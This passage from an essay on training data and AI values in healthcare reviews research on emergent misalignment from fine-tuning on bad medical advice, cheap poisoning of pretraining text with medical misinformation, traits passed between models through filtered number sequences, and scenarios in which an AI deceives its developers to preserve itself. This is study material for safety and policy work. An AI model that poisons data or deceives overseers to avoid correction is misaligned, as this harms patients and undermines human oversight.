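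Training on bad medical advice had a much worse effect. It made all 12 open models misaligned, and the larger ones more so. Misalignment appeared after about 39 percent of the training, and no model learned 90 percent of the task before becoming misaligned. Part of the explanation is that many of the 240 sentences concern harm and safety, which are also at issue in reckless advice to patients. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on a separate test. This offers little reassurance to anyone who fine-tunes on medical text, because harm to patients is what they most need to avoid.

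Other results from the past year vary widely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the rate stayed well under 1 percent. But according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3, an open model with only 7 billion weights, gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. It gave them most often to questions about safety and harm.

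The most recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), covers eight open models. Their susceptibility to misalignment ranges over almost the whole scale, and one of the two newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. Two of the others lost more than five percentage points of general ability during fine-tuning, which can look like misalignment because a less capable model gives worse answers.

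The repair may also be less impressive than it first looked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. Wang and colleagues repaired a different model with different data, so this does not refute their result, but a developer would be unwise to rely on 120 examples.

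Together, these studies support a limited form of the first view. Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its behaviour far beyond that subject, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. Medical advice seems to be among the riskier subjects.

### Deleting bad examples or correcting them

Rules on health data mostly remove records. They let patients withdraw, exclude small practices and bar data that a project does not need. It therefore matters whether removing bad examples works as well as adding good ones.

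*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares deleting bad training answers with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion weights on 6,849 bad medical answers mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. He picked a fixed share of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. He trained each version three times and tested it on 56 questions, with 20 answers to each. The share of bad answers in the table is calculated from his numbers.

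| What happened to the bad answers | Bad answers as a share of the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 percent | 28.5 percent |
| Deleted a quarter | 43 percent | 26.8 percent |
| Deleted half | 33 percent | 26.3 percent |
| Corrected a quarter | 37.5 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Corrected half | 25 percent | 14.1 percent |

Correcting a bad answer lowers the share of bad answers more than deleting it does, because the total stays the same. That does not explain the whole difference. Deleting half the bad answers left a third of the data bad, and correcting a quarter of them left a larger share bad. Yet the model trained on the data with deletions misbehaved more often. The good answers themselves seem to have helped.

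Epifano also tried deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The rate fell to 23.1 percent, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Correction also worked better than deletion for a second model and for bad financial advice.

All versions scored within one percentage point of the original model on standard medical exams, but the scores another model gave for the quality of their advice differed by more than 50 points out of 100. A regulator who saw only the exam results would have missed this difference.

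Deletion also depends on someone recognising what to delete. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences, which would have looked harmless to a reviewer, could still make another model misaligned. Hospital notes are not lists of numbers, but language models increasingly write clinical text, and a reviewer could not be sure of catching traits that one model passes to another through it.

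### A few falsehoods in a large collection

Bad examples can also enter a model earlier, in pretraining. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of The Pile, a large public collection of text, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens (words or parts of words) was enough to make harmful errors more likely. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, puts the increase in inaccurate answers at about 5 percent. The models trained on the misinformation did as well on the usual medical tests as models trained on the original text.

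These models were small, with 1.3 and 4 billion weights according to Alber and colleagues' supplement. The larger ones trained on 104.7 billion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 fake articles at the team's average length. Producing 50,000 such articles cost less than $100.

The percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the text in The Pile has nothing to do with any given vaccine or drug, and an attacker only needs to outweigh the few documents that do. But TechSpot reports that models trained on larger doses also made more harmful statements about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted, and that neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions fixed them. This favours the first view, because the later stages did not correct the data's effects in this case.

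But the models acquired false beliefs, not necessarily different values. A chatbot that wrongly tells Ana that metformin damages the heart may be trying to follow the same priorities as one that gets this right. The false belief may harm her as much as bad values would, but the remedy is different. Alber and colleagues checked the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages without changing the training data.

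### Filtering text and adding text

Deliberately filtering pretraining text also shows the difference between knowledge and behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents in the strictest version. The filtered models lacked this knowledge but did as well as the others on general tests. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant text restored little of it, whereas earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question.

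Filtering worked far less well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They guess that developers can remove a fact because it is precise and appears in few documents. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge, so a model could pick it up from almost anywhere. Some models may even need to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

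Tice and colleagues tested more directly whether the text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained four models of the same size, changing only that text, and gave each a set of scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers to preserve itself. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news stories and textbook chapters, in which an AI faced a similar situation. They left the other 1,503 without documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

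| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Ordinary text plus about 1 percent on AI behaving badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Ordinary text plus about 1 percent on AI behaving well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

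Removing discussion of AI helped, so O'Brien and colleagues' guess that filtering cannot change tendencies is probably too strong. But it required removing more than 9 percent of the documents, and adding 1 percent of chosen text helped much more. The improvement extended to the scenarios that had no matching documents.

The differences shrank after later training but did not vanish. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same fine-tuning, which included ordinary safety examples, and a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version trained on good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. That fits the idea that a model sometimes benefits from having seen what it should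 avoid, and it suggests that cleaner data may not improve behaviour in proportion.

The measure is limited because choosing between two printed options in an invented scenario is not the same as acting well over a long task. The amount of computing required also affects who can use the method. Each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, although the team got most of the benefit by adding the text only in the last 10 percent of training.

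### Whose priorities language models follow in clinical choices

Few of these experiments asked a model to weigh one patient against another, or a patient's health against her wishes. In *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) gave a standard questionnaire about personal values 20 times each to four models, all now old: Claude, Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then looked for links between the answers and the models' recommendations on ethical dilemmas in family medicine, and concluded that a model's value profile shapes its recommendations. The study could not show whether a profile came from the model's pretraining text, its fine-tuning or its developer's instructions.

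Emergency triage gives a firmer standard for judging models, because protocols specify whom to treat first. According to *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, commercial models did better than open ones, particularly because they undertreated patients less often. Reminding a model that it faced an ethical decision could make its choices worse. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore shift a model's priorities without any change to its weights or training data, as the second view would predict.

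Agreement with real doctors is weaker. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven models with the doctors' own triage of 39,375 patients at a university emergency department. The best models reached only moderate agreement on urgency. That is a reason for hospitals not to leave triage to them, but it does not show that the models had worse priorities, since the doctors may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

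### What carries over to models trained on coded records

All these experiments used language models. Prediction models such as Comet do not hold conversations, so Comet cannot give Ana bad advice on an unrelated subject.

There is also reason to doubt that anything like emergent misalignment could happen in such a model. If Wang and colleagues are right, the effect comes from characters that a model learned to imitate in web text. Comet learned nothing from web text, so it would have no harmful characters for bad examples to bring out. This is an inference from the likely mechanism, and an experiment could prove it wrong. For now, the figures from models trained on insecure code and bad medical advice are poor evidence about risk scores.

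Doctors' habits do carry over from the records into a model like Comet. Suppose a pool holds 100,000 emergency visits for chest pain, half of them by women. In this pool, heart disease is equally common in both sexes, but doctors ordered a heart test for 40 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. If sex is the only relevant difference between the patients, the model learns these probabilities. When a hospital uses the model's forecasts to reserve test appointments, they determine who gets one quickly.

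| Change to the data | Forecast for a man | Forecast for a woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| 5 percent of all patients opt out at random | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| The pool doubles the number of women, from the same hospitals | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| The developer removes sex, and nothing else in the record reveals it | 32.5 percent | 32.5 percent |
| The pool adds 10,000 women from hospitals that test 40 percent of them | 40 percent | 27.5 percent |

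Opt-outs and larger pools have no effect here, because the records removed or added reflect the same habit. Adding records from hospitals with better practice improves the forecast, but slowly, since the new records make up a sixth of the women's records. A developer could speed this up by giving the new records more weight.

Correction was the method that worked best for language models, but it can't be done honestly with health records. Epifano could replace a wrong answer with a right one because somebody knew the right answer. To correct a woman's record in the same way, the developer would have to insert a test that no doctor ordered. This would make the record false, and the forecast too if it was meant to predict what doctors will do.

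The developer could instead change the target from tests to diagnoses of heart disease, but this would not fully solve the problem. Suppose that 10 percent of both sexes have the disease and doctors find it only in people they test. If, within each sex, they test sick and healthy patients equally often, the records will show the disease in 4 percent of men and 2.5 percent of women, so the forecast for women will still be five-eighths of the forecast for men. A better target would be an event that gets recorded whatever the doctors decided earlier, such as a heart attack that needs emergency treatment, though even that misses people who die at home or whose heart attack nobody recognises.

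Alber and colleagues' finding about tiny shares of training data applies to pooled health records in one respect. Suppose a pool of 50 million people includes 400 with a rare disease, and one hospital mistakenly enters the code for it in 100 other patients' records. Those 100 people are 0.0002 percent of the pool but 20 percent of everyone with the code, so the model will learn a distorted picture of the disease. Outsiders cannot plant records in a hospital system as easily as they can plant articles on the web, so this is more a reason to check for coding errors than to fear sabotage.

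Language models that a company fine-tunes on hospital notes lie between the two cases. Because they produce text, the experiments on fine-tuning apply to them, and training one on careless notes might make it behave badly in other ways too. The risk is probably smaller than in the experiments, which mostly used wrong answers that a language model had been asked to write. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text by real people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Testing the model's advice before and after fine-tuning would show whether it had changed, but the European rules on releasing weights do not require such a test.

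### Four ways to influence a model's values

A health data access body has the most power over excluding content, which is the method that has the least effect on a model's values. It has some influence over who is included. It might argue that data on men alone are not adequate for a model that doctors will use on women, although the regulation does not spell this out. It cannot make a developer add examples or choose a particular target, but it can ask about both when it reviews an application.

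| Way to influence values | Language models | Models trained on coded records | Can a health data access body use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding content | Removes specific knowledge durably; weaker and less predictable for behaviour | Keeps a type of information, such as past costs, out of the forecast; does not change doctors' recorded habits | Yes, for the records it supplies; not for text or data the developer used elsewhere |
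| Changing who is included | The experiments here did not test it | Can reduce errors for missing groups; does little if the new records carry the same habits | Partly, through linkage, opt-outs and the check on adequacy; it cannot stop a developer from filtering patients out later |
| Adding chosen examples | The strongest effect in these experiments, for good or ill | Shifts the forecast towards the practice in the added records, in proportion to their number or weight | No, though it can see which datasets the developer plans to bring in |
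| Choosing the target | Developers add later targets, such as following instructions, to the first one of predicting text | Usually decisive, because it determines what the model ranks patients by | No, unless the project's purpose falls outside the law; it can ask the applicant to name and justify the target |
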